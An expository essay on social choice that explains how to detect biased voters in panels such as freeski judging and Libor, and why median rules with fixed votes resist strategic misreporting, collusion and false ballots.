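The freeski study suggests a simple test for any panel that keeps its scores, which is to count how often voters with a stake in a decision gave the panel's highest score. With n voters and no bias, they should do so about 1/n of the time, if ties for the highest score are broken at random. A second check is to compare the interested voter's score with the average of the others' scores for the same item.

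The test needs many decisions, so a committee that votes once a year will never have enough records to use it. If a panel of five makes 100 decisions, an unbiased member will usually give the top report between 12 and 28 per cent of the time, so a share of 28 per cent is weak evidence of bias. Before trimming, the men's events had 797 runs with a judge from the skier's own country, enough to make the same share convincing.

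Many reports at the ends of the scale are another warning sign, and the laboratory experiments on averages and light trimming produced this pattern. But it is evidence only if few people plausibly want the extremes. In the town that divides its budget between two kinds of school, all the reports are honest even though they are all at the ends of the scale.

When misreporting is risky, people who exaggerate may avoid the most extreme reports. Youle reasons that a bank that wants a lower Libor gains nothing by reporting far below the cut-off where the rule starts dropping reports, and is more likely to be caught if it does, so its reports should cluster around the cut-off. Youle used a statistical model to estimate what banks would report if their reports reflected only their borrowing costs, and found that the actual reports clustered around the cut-off far more than the model predicted.

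That is evidence about the panel as a whole, but nobody could identify a false report from a particular bank on a particular day from the Libor figures alone. The highest and lowest dollar reports were on average 12 basis points apart, while traders asked for shifts of one or two. Banks' ranks in the panel also changed constantly for honest reasons, such as needing more cash on some days than on others. Deutsche Bank's Australian dollar report was below the counted range on 21 per cent of days and above it on 23 per cent.

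When a trader asked for a high three-month Euribor report on 19 February 2007, there was little sign of it in the banks' reports. The Financial Services Authority found that Barclays raised its figure by two basis points. On the previous working day 26 banks had reported more than Barclays, and now only one did. Barclays had moved past more than half the panel, but in Eisl and colleagues' data for 2005 to mid-2007 it moved by 18 per cent of the panel on an average day. Over hundreds of days, some jumps this large would happen innocently.

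An investigator also couldn't tell whether a bank wanted the rate higher or lower, because its contracts were private and changed from day to day. A judge scoring an athlete from their own country, by contrast, always has the same reason to push the score up.

Comparing Libor with a market rate from outside the panel worked better. Youle reports that before August 2007 banks' dollar reports were usually 6 to 12 basis points above the rate that buyers were bidding for dollar deposits in the market. Libor then fell to 10 to 40 basis points below that rate and stayed there for about four years. Anomalies like this helped prompt the investigations, although honest estimates might also have been wrong, because banks had almost stopped lending to each other. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) proposes unusual volatility in the rate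 as a further sign of collusion. A financial crisis also makes the rate volatile, so that sign would be least useful when reports are most open to abuse.

The proof came from emails, instant messages and recorded calls, which showed who wanted what and on which day. The figures alone did not show this. A group that expects its members to have a stake in the result can collect some of this evidence in advance by having them declare their interests before they report and record how they reached their figures. The CFTC imposed similar duties on Barclays, requiring the bank to base its reports mainly on its own transactions, record how it arrived at them, and stop its traders from improperly contacting the staff who submitted them.

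## Take the median and choose its fixed votes

Caps and light trimming leave most voters with a reason to exaggerate. The median rule removes that reason if voters act alone and have single-peaked preferences. By Moulin's theorem, essentially every other rule with this property is also a median of the real reports and some fixed votes. A group that wants honest reports therefore mainly has to decide where to put the fixed votes.

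### Why a false report can't help

Suppose the number of voters is odd, and hold every report fixed except one voter's. There is an even number of other reports, so they have two middle ones, a and b, with a the lower. The outcome is the median of a, b and her own report, so it stays between a and b whatever she reports. If her report is below a, the outcome is a. If it is above b, the outcome is b. If it is in between, the outcome is the number she reported.

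If her peak lies inside the window, an honest report gives her the peak. If her peak is below a, an honest report gives a, and any other report gives a or something higher. Higher outcomes are further from her peak, so she likes them no better. The same holds in reverse if her peak is above b. She therefore never gains by misreporting, so the median rule is strategy-proof.

In the council of three, the other two reports are 40 and 50, so Ada's window runs from 40 to 50. Her honest report of 30 already gets her 40, the end she prefers. Ben's window runs from 30 to 50 and contains his peak.

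The proof assumes nothing about how the others chose their reports, so Ada doesn't have to guess whether Cleo is exaggerating.

Voters have a window under the average rule too. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in voting over budget allocations*, call its width the potential impact of a vote. Suppose four people vote on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other three average 20. The fourth can bring the outcome anywhere from 15 to 40, but it moves only a quarter as far as her report, so to get 30 she has to write 60. Under the median rule, any report inside a voter's window becomes the outcome, so she can get 30 by writing 30 if it is in her window.

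The average's window is always 100/n wide on this scale, but the width of the median's window depends on the other reports. If four of eight colleagues report 0 and four report 100, the ninth voter can set the median anywhere from 0 to 100. If all eight report 50, she can't change it.

### When the number of voters is even

Suppose four voters honestly report 0, 10, 20 and 30. The median is usually defined as the average of the two middle reports, which is 15 here. If the voter at 20 reports 30 instead, the middle reports become 10 and 30, and the outcome is 20, her peak. Similarly, the voter at 10 could get 10 by reporting 0. Puppe and Rollmann point out that only the two middle voters can gain this way. They have to exaggerate for the same reason as under the average rule, because each middle report counts for only half of the outcome.

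If everyone exaggerates on a scale from 0 to 100, the two low voters report 0, the voter at 30 reports 100 and the voter at 20 reports 40. The middle reports are 0 and 40, so the outcome is 20, and no voter or group can do better by changing their reports. In general, this kind of exaggeration leads to the median of the two middle peaks and the midpoint of the scale, here 10, 20 and 50. Averaging the middle reports therefore has the same effect as adding a fixed vote at the midpoint, except that some voters have to misreport. The damage is limited because the outcome stays between the two middle peaks.

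The simplest fix is to announce in advance that the rule will always take the lower middle report (10), or always the upper one (20). Another is to add one fixed vote, which makes the total odd. If the fixed vote is last year's figure and that was 12, the outcome is 12. If it was 50, the outcome is 20, because it must lie between the two middle reports. Counting the chair's report twice also makes the total odd and keeps honest reporting the best strategy, but the chair's report then sets the outcome over a wider range than anyone else's.

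Even a group with an odd number of members often doesn't know how many will turn up, so its written rule should cover both odd and even turnouts.

### Moulin's theorem

Nakada and Yoshimura restate a result Moulin proved in 1980. A rule that treats voters alike and never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers another is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed votes. The total, 2n − 1, is always odd, so there is always a single middle value.

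Half of this follows from the window argument. Fixed votes are reports that never change, so they can be counted among the "other reports" a voter faces.

The other half says that nothing else works. To see why, start again with one voter and hold the other reports fixed. Let c be the outcome if she reports the bottom of the scale and d the outcome if she reports the top. Under a strategy-proof rule, her honest outcome must lie between her peak and any outcome she could get by lying, since otherwise some voter with that peak would prefer the lie. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, shows in a few lines what this implies for a single voter:

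- If her report r is between c and d, the outcome lies between r and c and also between r and d, so it must be r.
- If r is below c, the outcome lies between r and c. It can't be lower than c, because a voter whose peak is at the bottom would then have a reason to lie, so it is c.
- If r is above d, the outcome is d for the same reason.

The outcome is therefore the median of r, c and d. This means that if the outcome is above her report, she could have reported the bottom of the scale without changing the outcome, and if it is below, she could have reported the top.

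Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) base their proof on this last fact in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. Suppose the outcome is x, nobody reported exactly x, and k of the n voters reported something higher. Moving those k reports to the top of the scale and the other n − k to the bottom, one at a time, leaves the outcome at x. Since the rule treats voters alike, x depends only on k, so call it f(k). The n + 1 numbers f(0), f(1), ..., f(n) are the fixed votes. They never fall as k rises, so k of the other fixed votes are at or below x and n − k are at or above it. Adding the n − k reports below x and the k reports above it gives n votes on each side, so x is the median. A similar count works when x is somebody's report.

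If every figure on the scale can win, f(0) is the bottom of the scale and f(n) is the top. These two fixed votes cancel, leaving n − 1 others.

Rules that keep all n + 1 fixed votes can put a floor and a ceiling on the outcome. Suppose the law requires a council of three to spend between 20 and 60. With fixed votes at 20, 20, 60 and 60, the outcome is the plain median of the council's votes if that is within the limits and the nearer limit otherwise, and no member gains by lying.

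The theorem also gives a test for any proposed rule. The first step is to compute the rule's result for each number of voters reporting the top, from 0 to n, while the rest report the bottom. If the rule is strategy-proof, it always returns the median of the reports and those n + 1 results. Allouah and colleagues' rule, which pulls the outcome towards a default, passes this test. With a default of £60, a bound of £5 and three voters, its fixed votes are at £45, £55, £65 and £75. Three reports of £100 then give £75, the same as the original formula.

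### Where to put the fixed votes

The five voters with peaks of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100 need four fixed votes.

| Fixed votes | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 25 | Plain median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | Lowest report wins |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 15 | Second-lowest report wins |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 85 | Highest report wins |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | Figure leaves 30 only if all five want it to go the same way |
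| 0, 30, 30, 100 | 30 | Figure leaves 30 only if four of the five want it to go the same way |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | Same as the average rule when everyone exaggerates |

Fixed votes at last year's figure work like a supermajority requirement. Suppose last year's figure was 30 and the rule adds two fixed votes there. If four members want 5, 10, 15 and 20 and the fifth wants 85, the outcome falls to 20, the smallest cut that any of the four asked for.

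The fixed votes determine how many voters it takes to bring the outcome up to a given figure. With n voters and n − 1 fixed votes, the outcome is at least y if at least n of the 2n − 1 votes are at y or above. The number of voters needed is therefore n minus the number of fixed votes at or above y. With five voters and fixed votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80, it takes one voter to reach any figure up to 20, two up to 40, three up to 60, four up to 80, and all five for anything higher. Under the plain median, it takes three voters to reach any figure.

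An assembly can therefore run these rules by show of hands. Most European parliaments vote on the options one after another until one gets a majority. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2017) shows that this method, with a separate majority requirement for each option, can reproduce any strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and follows a unanimous wish. The designer can then look for the requirements that give voters the highest total satisfaction.

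Jennings and colleagues write the requirement as a curve that gives, for each figure, the share of voters who must want at least that much for the result to reach it. For the plain median the curve is flat at one half. When turnout varies, a curve is easier to use than a list of fixed votes, because the list has to change with the number of voters and the curve doesn't. The requirement also determines the result when the number of voters is even. With four voters at 0, 10, 20 and 30, the result is 20 if at least half must want a figure that high, and 10 if more than half must. Jennings and colleagues prove that the rule is consistent exactly when it uses the same curve for groups of every size. Consistent means that if two committees separately arrive at the same figure, they also arrive at it when they vote together.

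Whoever places the fixed votes has a good deal of power, as does whoever sets the ends of the scale, so the group should settle both before anyone knows the proposals.

### The average's outcome without the lies

Evenly spaced fixed votes suit a group that likes what the average does but not the contest to exaggerate. LeGrand and Cytron, in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, arrived at this rule by considering sites that publish average ratings, where a reviewer who can see the current average has a reason to overstate. Their remedy is to collect honest ratings and have a computer exaggerate for everyone.

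Their example is the 1983 film *Videodrome*, which five critics had rated .4, .7, .8, .8 and .88. Every vote starts at 0, and the critics reply once each, from the highest rating down. The critic at .88 wants the votes to total 4.4 but can only add 1. The two at .8 also vote 1. The critic at .7 wants a total of 3.5, and the votes already add up to 3, so this critic votes .5. The critic at .4 votes 0. Nobody would now change their vote, and the average is 3.5/5 = .7.

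The fixed votes give the same answer in one step. For five voters they are at .2, .4, .6 and .8, and the nine numbers in order are

.2, .4, .4, .6, **.7**, .8, .8, .8, .88.

The honest ratings have a mean of .716 and a median of .8. If the critic at .88 reports 1 instead, the mean rises to .74, but the outcome under LeGrand and Cytron's rule stays at .7. That outcome also stays the same if the critic at .4 reports 0.

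If the computer may cast votes from −99 to 100, the rule becomes the ordinary median. The five votes become −99, −99, 2, 100 and 100, which average .8, the median of the original reports. The fixed votes now lie off the scale, two on each side, so they cancel out.

The average rule and the evenly spaced median give the same outcome when everyone exaggerates, but not when only some people do. Among the five voters with peaks from 5 to 85, one-sided exaggeration could pull the plain average up to 49 or down to 30. With fixed votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the outcome is 40 whichever side exaggerates, so honest voters lose nothing to those who exaggerate.

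Jennings and colleagues show that this is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional, meaning that when every voter reports either the top or the bottom of the scale, the outcome equals the share who report the top. In the town with two kinds of school, it gives the minority's schools 40 per cent of the budget. They also show that if peaks are equally likely to be anywhere on the scale and voters' losses grow with the square of the distance, no other strategy-proof rule does better on average.

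The rule keeps some of the average's faults. Its outcome still depends on where the scale ends. It also overrides majorities. When the outcome is 40, the voters at 5, 15 and 25 would all prefer 25. Nakada and Yoshimura argue for the median because it rules out such outcomes, since the middle peak is the only choice to which no majority could possibly prefer another. When they require only that a rule that chooses an option also choose any other option a majority is certain to prefer to it, they get what they call quantile rules. These give a range around the median, such as everything from the second-lowest peak to the second-highest (15 to 65 here), and somebody still has to pick a number from it.

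### When voters report ranges

Some groups have to agree on a range, such as opening hours or the limits of an acceptable fee. If a majority decides each point separately, the result can have a gap. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2026) gives the example of three people who would allow the ranges 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. A majority allows everything between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 5, but only one person allows 3.5. Taking the median of the lower ends (1, 2, 4) and the median of the upper ends (3, 5, 6) gives 2 to 5, with no gap.

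Miller is interested in courts that judge conduct by community standards. In a defamation case, for example, some people might find a statement too far to the left and others too far to the right. His "endpoint rules" set the lower limit at one chosen rank among people's lower limits and the upper limit at another among their upper limits. These rules range from allowing whatever anyone allows to using the median for both limits.

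Yu studies voters who have a favourite range and like a range less as either of its ends moves away from that favourite. When the number of voters is odd, taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends is the only rule that treats voters alike, is strategy-proof and never picks a range when everyone would prefer another. When the number is even, no rule has all three properties.

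For example, two of four library trustees want to open from 8:00 to 20:00, and the other two from 13:00 to 15:00. Taking the lower middle report at each end gives 8:00 to 15:00. But all four might prefer 13:00 to 20:00, the first two because they care most about the evening and the others because they dislike early starts more than late finishes. Taking the earlier start and the later finish gives 8:00 to 20:00, which avoids the problem here. But if two trustees wanted 8:00 to 9:00 and two wanted 19:00 to 20:00, that rule would keep the library open all day when all four might prefer a single hour at lunchtime. So with an even number of trustees, the library has to give up one of the three properties, and it is probably least harmful to accept an occasional range that everyone could improve on.

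Lederer's *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* also lets voters support a range of neighbouring options, and extends Moulin's medians to such votes with a class called position-threshold rules.

### What the median ignores

The median doesn't depend on how far away the losing votes are. LeGrand and Cytron use the votes 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 as an example of what they call majority tyranny. The median is 0, as it would be if the last two people hadn't voted.

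Whether it is a fault depends on how losses grow with distance. If each extra pound away from a voter's peak hurts her as much as the last, the median always gives the smallest total loss, because moving the outcome up a pound from the median helps fewer than half the voters and hurts each of the others by the same amount. If losses instead grow with the square of the distance, so that being 60 away is four times as bad as being 30 away, the average of honest reports gives the smallest total.

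| Outcome for peaks of 5, 15, 25, 65, 85 | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (median) | 130 | 5,700 |
| 39 (honest average) | 144 | 4,720 |
| 40 (evenly spaced fixed votes) | 145 | 4,725 |

The evenly spaced median comes very close here to the average of honest reports, without needing anyone to report honestly when it goes against their interests. A group that worries about leaving a minority badly disappointed has good reason to prefer it to the plain median.

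### When voters hold information that others need

The proof that a voter can't gain by misreporting assumes that she knows her own peak. A member of an expert panel may not, because the number she prefers depends on what the other members have found out.

*Voting with Interdependent Values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2022) models each voter's peak as a weighted average of her own finding and the mean of everyone else's. Suppose five members each run a test that returns either 0 or 100, and each gives equal weight to her own result and the mean of the others'. Three get 100 and two get 0. If they pooled their results, the three would want 75, the average of 100 and 50, and the other two would want 37.5, the average of 0 and 75. The median peak would then be 75, but the median finding is 100, which no member would want after seeing the others' results.

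With only two possible results, a rule can have members report their findings and then choose 75, and honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Members can reach the same outcome by voting. The chair puts the two most extreme remaining options to a vote, announces the tally, drops the loser and repeats. Members learn from the first tally how many results went each way. Working through the options from one end can fail, because members then learn about only one side.

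When findings are finer, a member can overstate hers a little, and Gershkov and colleagues prove that no rule can then guarantee the outcome an informed majority would choose. The median rule still meets a weaker standard by choosing the figure that would beat every other in a vote among members who know only their own findings.

Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, finds that the average gives higher total satisfaction than the median if the designer chooses the best set of allowed reports and the members' information is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. This holds for any number of members, however much they depend on each other's information, and for large groups it also holds for many other distributions. Rosar (2007), in *Essays in mechanism design*, had already concluded that a designer should limit how far each member can move the decision but never throw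 away the extreme positions.

A small case without any shared information shows why the limits matter. Three voters have peaks that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each knows only her own, and losses grow with the square of the distance. Under the average rule a voter expects the other two reports to add up to 100, so her best report is three times her peak minus 100, cut off at the limits. If the limits are 20 and 80, everyone with a peak below 40 reports 20 and everyone above 60 reports 80. Working out the average loss for each rule gives:

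| Rule | Average squared distance from a voter's peak |
|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 556 |
| Average, reports limited to 20–80 | 600 |
| Median with fixed votes at 33.3 and 66.7 | 617 |
| Plain median | 667 |
| Average, reports allowed from 0 to 100 | 679 |

The limits of 20 and 80 are the best pair for this case. They turn the average from the worst rule in the table into the best one available, since nobody can make people report honestly. The limits don't have to be exact, as the average still beats the plain median with limits of 5 and 95 or of 35 and 65. The differences are modest, however, and the typical miss (the square root) is between 24 and 26 points in every row.

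The advantage of the capped average depends on the designer knowing roughly where the peaks will fall. If all three voters wanted less than 15, limits of 20 and 80 would force the outcome up to 20, whereas the plain median would stay below 15. The advantage also depends on squared losses. If each extra point of distance from a voter's peak adds the same loss, and voters know their own peaks, the median is best whatever the limits. The case for the average is therefore strongest for a panel of experts who share a goal, know the plausible range fairly well and hold different evidence, and weakest for people who simply want different amounts.

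### Whether the median puts people off voting

People might vote less often under the median than under the average, because most votes don't change the median, while every vote moves the average a little. Puppe and Rollmann tested this in July 2017 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. They emailed 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, and asked each group to divide €100 between a student bike workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the average and half the median.

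| | Average rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted | 74 of 255 (29.0%) | 66 of 255 (25.9%) |
| Mean change in the outcome caused by one vote | €4.48 | €7.90 |
| Voters who said their vote was not truthful | 5 (6.8%) | 6 (9.1%) |
| Mean amount given to the bike workshop | €64.97 | €70.47 |

Turnout was slightly lower under the median, but the difference could easily be chance. After controlling for sex, Puppe and Rollmann estimate a gap of 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4. The data are consistent with anything from a 4-point gain under the median to an 11-point loss, so they rule out a collapse in turnout but not a noticeable drop.

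Perhaps surprisingly, the votes that students did cast moved the median further than the average. A typical group had only four or five voters, and their figures were spread widely, so the middle votes were far apart and one vote could move the median a long way. In a large group whose members mostly agree, a single vote would move the median much less.

The average rule didn't produce more extreme votes than the median either. In laboratory experiments, most votes under the average are at the ends of the scale, but the students in this study had no money of their own at stake and didn't know what the others wanted. Their truthfulness was also self-reported. The choice of rule may matter less than the theory suggests for a low-stakes vote among people who don't expect a fight, but a group should be cautious about assuming this for a vote on its members' own pay.

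The untruthful votes under the median are more puzzling, because most of them couldn't have helped the voter. One student who wanted 85 and expected an outcome of 75 reported 100. Another, who wanted 30 and expected 40, reported 1. Both thought their group had an odd number of voters, in which case an honest vote would have worked just as well. The emails explained how the median worked but didn't say that honesty was the best strategy. An organiser who adopts a median could say so on the ballot and also state the rule for an even number of votes. This experiment used the average of the two middle proposals, which is the only version of the median that lets a voter in the middle gain by exaggerating.

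## Check whether the median can still be moved

An organiser can promise voters that honesty is their best strategy under a median only if each of them has single-peaked preferences, acts alone, casts exactly one ballot and wants the outcome to be close to the figure she reports. Even then, the group can settle on a figure that most of its members dislike. The organiser can check all of this before the vote.

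### Voters who want all or nothing

Suppose a council of five votes on how much to spend on a footbridge, from 0 to 100 thousand pounds, and the bridge costs 100 thousand. One member, Dora, thinks a partly funded bridge is worthless. She likes 100 best and 0 second, and among the sums in between she prefers smaller ones because they waste less. Her preferences are not single-peaked, since she prefers 0 to 40 although 40 is closer to her peak.

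Whether Dora gains by lying depends on what the other four report. If they report 0, 0, 40 and 70, her honest report of 100 makes the median 40. If she reports 0 instead, the median is 0, which she prefers. But if the others report 0, 40, 100 and 100, her honest report gets the bridge built, while reporting 0 lowers the median to 40, so it isn't built.

Dora gives the other members no reason to lie, because a voter with single-peaked preferences does best by reporting honestly whatever the others report. They may still dislike the result, as the members at 40 and 70 do when Dora's lie moves the outcome to 0.

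Preferences like hers are likely whenever money buys nothing until it reaches a threshold. The simplest remedy is to put only useful figures on the ballot. If the choice is between a bridge and no bridge, a majority vote between 0 and 100 gives nobody a reason to vote against her own preference. If 60 would buy a narrower bridge, the ballot can offer 0, 60 and 100. Dora's preferences over those three figures are single-peaked if she would rather have the narrower bridge than none.

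### How much such a voter has to know

Dora can lie safely once she knows that full funding is impossible. The median of five reports is 100 only if at least three of them are 100. If she has seen three of the other four reports and all are below 100, the bridge is lost whatever she reports. She then wants the outcome to be as low as possible, and reporting 0 can lower the median but never raise it. If she has seen only two reports below 100, the other two members might both report 100, and she would then lose the bridge by lying.

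Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, turns this into a measure of how well a rule resists manipulation. It is the smallest number of other reports a voter must see before some misreport might help her and cannot hurt her. For a median of n reports and n − 1 fixed votes, when voters may have any preferences with a single favourite, the answer is

1 + the smaller of the numbers of fixed votes at the two ends of the scale.

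The plain median of five reports equals the median you get by adding two fixed votes at each end, so the number is 3, as in Dora's case. For any odd n, the number is (n + 1)/2, and no other placement of the fixed votes does as well.

| Fixed votes for five voters | Other reports a voter must see |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 (plain median) | 3 |
| 0, 30, 30, 100 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 (second-lowest report wins) | 2 |
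| 20, 40, 60, 80 (the average's outcome without the lies) | 1 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 1 |

The evenly spaced fixed votes do badly because the outcome can rise above 80 only if all five voters report more than 80. If even one voter reports 70, Dora knows she won't get her bridge. A group that chooses these fixed votes to protect a minority therefore needs to be more confident that its members' preferences are single-peaked.

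Yoshimura also proves a limit for a much wider class of rules, covering every rule that uses only voters' favourites, treats voters alike, selects any unanimous favourite and keeps the winning option when another voter switches to it. Under any such rule, there is some situation in which a voter who sees half of the reports (rounded up) can lie safely.

The measure applies to voters who take no risks. Suppose Dora has seen no reports but thinks each of the other four voters has a one in ten chance of reporting 100. The chance that at least two of them do is about 5 per cent, so she may well report 0 and give up the small chance of a bridge. Sealed ballots and no running totals keep reports hidden, but voters can still make good guesses about them.

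### Why another measure ranks the median among the worst

Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. For each rule, they identify the preferences that would let a voter gain by misreporting, for at least one set of reports by the others. One rule is more manipulable than another if its set of such preferences includes all of the other's and some more. By this test, the plain median is among the most manipulable medians with fixed votes.

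Three voters can use either the plain median of their reports or a median that also counts fixed votes at 30 and 60. One voter, Eve, most prefers 50 and likes outcomes less as they fall towards 30. She likes every figure below 30 less than 30 itself, but she prefers 10 to 20. If the others report 10 and 20, an honest report gives her 20 under the plain median and a report of 0 gives her 10, so she gains by lying. With the fixed votes, an honest report gives her 30 and a report of 0 gives her 20, so she loses by lying. As long as she reports 50, the fixed votes keep the outcome between 30 and 60, so her preference for 10 over 20 never matters.

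The plain median has no such protection. With an odd number of voters, the others can set a voter's window anywhere on the scale if half report its lower end and half report its upper end. Any gain that is possible under some set of fixed votes is therefore also possible under the plain median.

Arribillaga and Massó ask whether a voter who knows every report can gain by misreporting, and Yoshimura asks how many reports she must know to do so. Fixed votes inside the scale rule out some outcomes, so fewer kinds of preference let a voter gain this way. But they also make it easier for a voter like Dora to see that her favourite is out of reach. With fixed votes at 30 and 60, the result is 100 only if all three voters report 100, so she needs to see only one report below 100 to know she can't get it. Yoshimura's measure seems more useful for sealed ballots, and Arribillaga and Massó's for a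 small committee whose members know each other's views.

Voters can also tell a cruder kind of lie, one that improves the best or the worst result they could possibly get. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022) call this an obvious manipulation in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, and show that a median with fixed votes prevents it only if the lowest and highest fixed votes are at the ends of the scale or one step inside them. The plain median meets this condition for any odd group of three or more, but the evenly spaced fixed votes do not.

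### Groups that act together

A group of voters can't move the median by changing their reports together without making at least one member worse off. Suppose the honest median is m and a group changes its reports so that the outcome rises. With n voters and n odd, at least (n + 1)/2 of the honest reports are at m or below. For the median to rise above m, at least one of those voters must now report more than m. Her preferred number is m or lower, so the new outcome is further from it than m was, and she is worse off. The same argument works in reverse if the outcome falls.

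The argument also holds with fixed votes. Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices*, credit Moulin with noticing that his rules resist groups as well as individuals. They also prove that resistance to groups can fail when the possible outcomes don't lie on a single line.

The argument shows only that somebody loses, and others can compensate her. Suppose the peaks are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, and each voter loses £1 for every point between the outcome and her peak. If the voter at 25 reports 65, the outcome rises from 25 to 65. She loses £40, and the voters at 65 and 85 gain £40 each. If they each pay her £25, all three are better off.

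The voters at 5 and 15 would lose £40 each, so they have reason to make a counter-offer. If all voters have the same stake and can bargain, these two can afford to outbid the other side, because the median is the outcome with the smallest total loss. The median can be moved when stakes are unequal or only one side is organised. If the voter at 85 owns the firm that will get the contract, for example, she may be able to pay far more than the others.

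Buying votes can be cheap in a larger group with many voters near the middle. Suppose 101 voters have one peak at each whole number from 0 to 100, so the median is 50, and each voter loses £1 for every point between the result and their peak. To raise the median to 60, the ten voters with peaks from 50 to 59 must all report 60. Those from 55 to 59 lose nothing, and the other five lose £30 between them. The 41 voters at 60 or above gain £410 in total, so they can cover that loss.

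Secret ballots make such deals easier to break. If the voter at 50 takes the money and reports 50 anyway, the outcome falls back to 50, and nobody can prove who broke the deal. But in the group of five there is only one seller, so the buyer can tell from the published outcome whether she kept the deal. Secrecy therefore protects a small committee less, especially if its members can reward each other with favours at the next meeting.

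### When everyone reports the same wrong figure

Like the council's three members, the group of five can get stuck at 70 if they all report it, perhaps because it was last year's figure and each expects the others to repeat it. Núñez and Xefteris (2017) note more generally, in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, that asking people for their peaks under a median with fixed votes need not produce the outcome the rule gives for their true peaks.

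Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, treat this as a serious drawback of strategy-proof rules. They call a rule secure if honest reporting is always a best strategy and every equilibrium gives the same outcome as honest reports. When voters have single-peaked preferences and make no payments, they prove that a secure rule must either be a dictatorship or sometimes choose a figure when everyone would prefer another. To rule out every equilibrium in which voters report the same false figure, someone must be able to move the outcome alone when all the others agree. They show that if the rule also respects unanimous preferences, this person decides every outcome.

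Payments remove the difficulty. Under a scheme that goes back to the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each voter pays for the loss her report causes the others. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have peaks of 30, 40 and 50, and each loses the square of their distance from the outcome, in pence. The scheme picks the outcome with the smallest total loss, which is the average of the reports.

Without Ada, the best outcome for Ben and Cleo would be 45, where their losses total 50p. Her honest report of 30 lowers the outcome to 40 and raises their losses to 100p, so she pays the 50p increase. Adding her own loss of 100p brings her total to 150p. If she reports 0, the outcome is her peak of 30, but she pays 450p. Honesty is her single best report whatever the others do, so the three reports of 70 are no longer an equilibrium, and the group gets a true average. But the organiser must know how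 voters' losses grow as the outcome moves away from their peaks and be able to express those losses in money. The payments also must not go back to the voters in a way that rewards particular reports.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people follow such incentives. Saijo and colleagues cite studies of payment schemes of this type, and of auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Very few participants revealed their true valuations, even though honesty was a best strategy in all of these studies.

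The evidence on the median is more encouraging. In Louis and colleagues' experiment with students in Cyprus, groups using the median ended close to the middle peak, so they can't often have been stuck on a figure far from it. But the students could see one another's votes and had no customary figure to repeat. The median is more likely to get stuck in a sealed ballot with last year's figure printed at the top.

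There is also a theoretical reason to expect shared false figures to be rare. In the group of five, the voter at 5 gains nothing by reporting 70, because the outcome would be the same if she reported 5. Bailey and Tovey, in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, use a criterion of "minimal dishonesty" to discard such equilibria, and say that experimental data support this criterion. If people lie only when it helps them, three honest voters are enough to move the outcome away from 70. With fixed votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80, two are enough to lower it to 60.

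*On the implementation of the median* proposes taking the median of the different values that voters announce, ignoring repeats. Five reports of 70 then count as one, so a single dissenter has as much weight as all five together. In every equilibrium, this rule selects the median of the voters' preferred values, and honest reports remain best in almost all cases.

The drawback is that sincere members who report the same number are also counted only once. If four members want 40 and one wants 90, the four have to write slightly different figures, such as 39.8, 39.9, 40 and 40.1, to keep their majority. The rule therefore works much better on fine scales than on scores from 1 to 10.

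An organiser who doesn't want to change the rule can leave last year's figure off the ballot and let members talk before voting. Under the plain median, any majority that wants a lower figure can get one if its members know they are a majority.

### Extra ballots and missing ones

The proofs for the median assume a fixed list of voters. Suppose the voter at 85 casts two extra ballots at 85. The reports are then 5, 15, 25, 65, 85, 85 and 85, and the median rises from 25 to 65. Two more would raise it to 85. Every two extra ballots on one side move the median one place in the ranking, which matters much more in a small group than in a large one with closely spaced reports.

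Absences can move the median just as far. If the voters at 5 and 15 stay home, the remaining reports are 25, 65 and 85, and the median is again 65. Checking identities wouldn't catch this, because nobody has lied.

Some rules give no voter a reason to invent identities. In 2011 the computer scientists Taiki Todo, Atsushi Iwasaki and Makoto Yokoo worked out which rules have this property when voters have single-peaked preferences. If such a rule also treats voters alike and never chooses a figure when everyone prefers another, all its fixed votes must equal one target figure.

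To see why, suppose two voters have peaks at 0 and 100, and the outcome is c. The voter at 0 could cast extra ballots at 0. For this not to help her, one ballot at 100 and one or more at 0 must give at least c. The voter at 100 could do the same at 100, so one ballot at 0 and one or more at 100 must give at most c. The outcome never falls when a report rises, so every mix of zeros and hundreds gives c. The outcomes for these mixes are the rule's fixed votes.

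With a target of 30, the figure moves only if every report is on the same side of 30, and then only to the nearest report. The voter at 85 can't move it by casting extra ballots, because the reports below 30 still count. But a single person can block any change. If 999 people want 85 and one wants 20, the figure stays at 30. The rule also doesn't protect people who don't vote. If the voters at 5, 15 and 25 all stay home, the figure jumps to 65.

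A group that can put an upper limit on the number of false ballots has a milder option. For each false ballot it fears, it adds one fixed vote at last year's figure. Suppose last year's figure was 30 and a group of five fears two false ballots. The five real votes, two false ballots and two fixed votes make nine, so the outcome can rise above 30 only if at least five votes are above 30. At most two of those are false, so at least three real voters must want the increase. With the two false ballots at 85, the outcome is 30 instead of 65. If there are no false ballots, the figure moves only if at least four of the five members vote to move it in the same direction.

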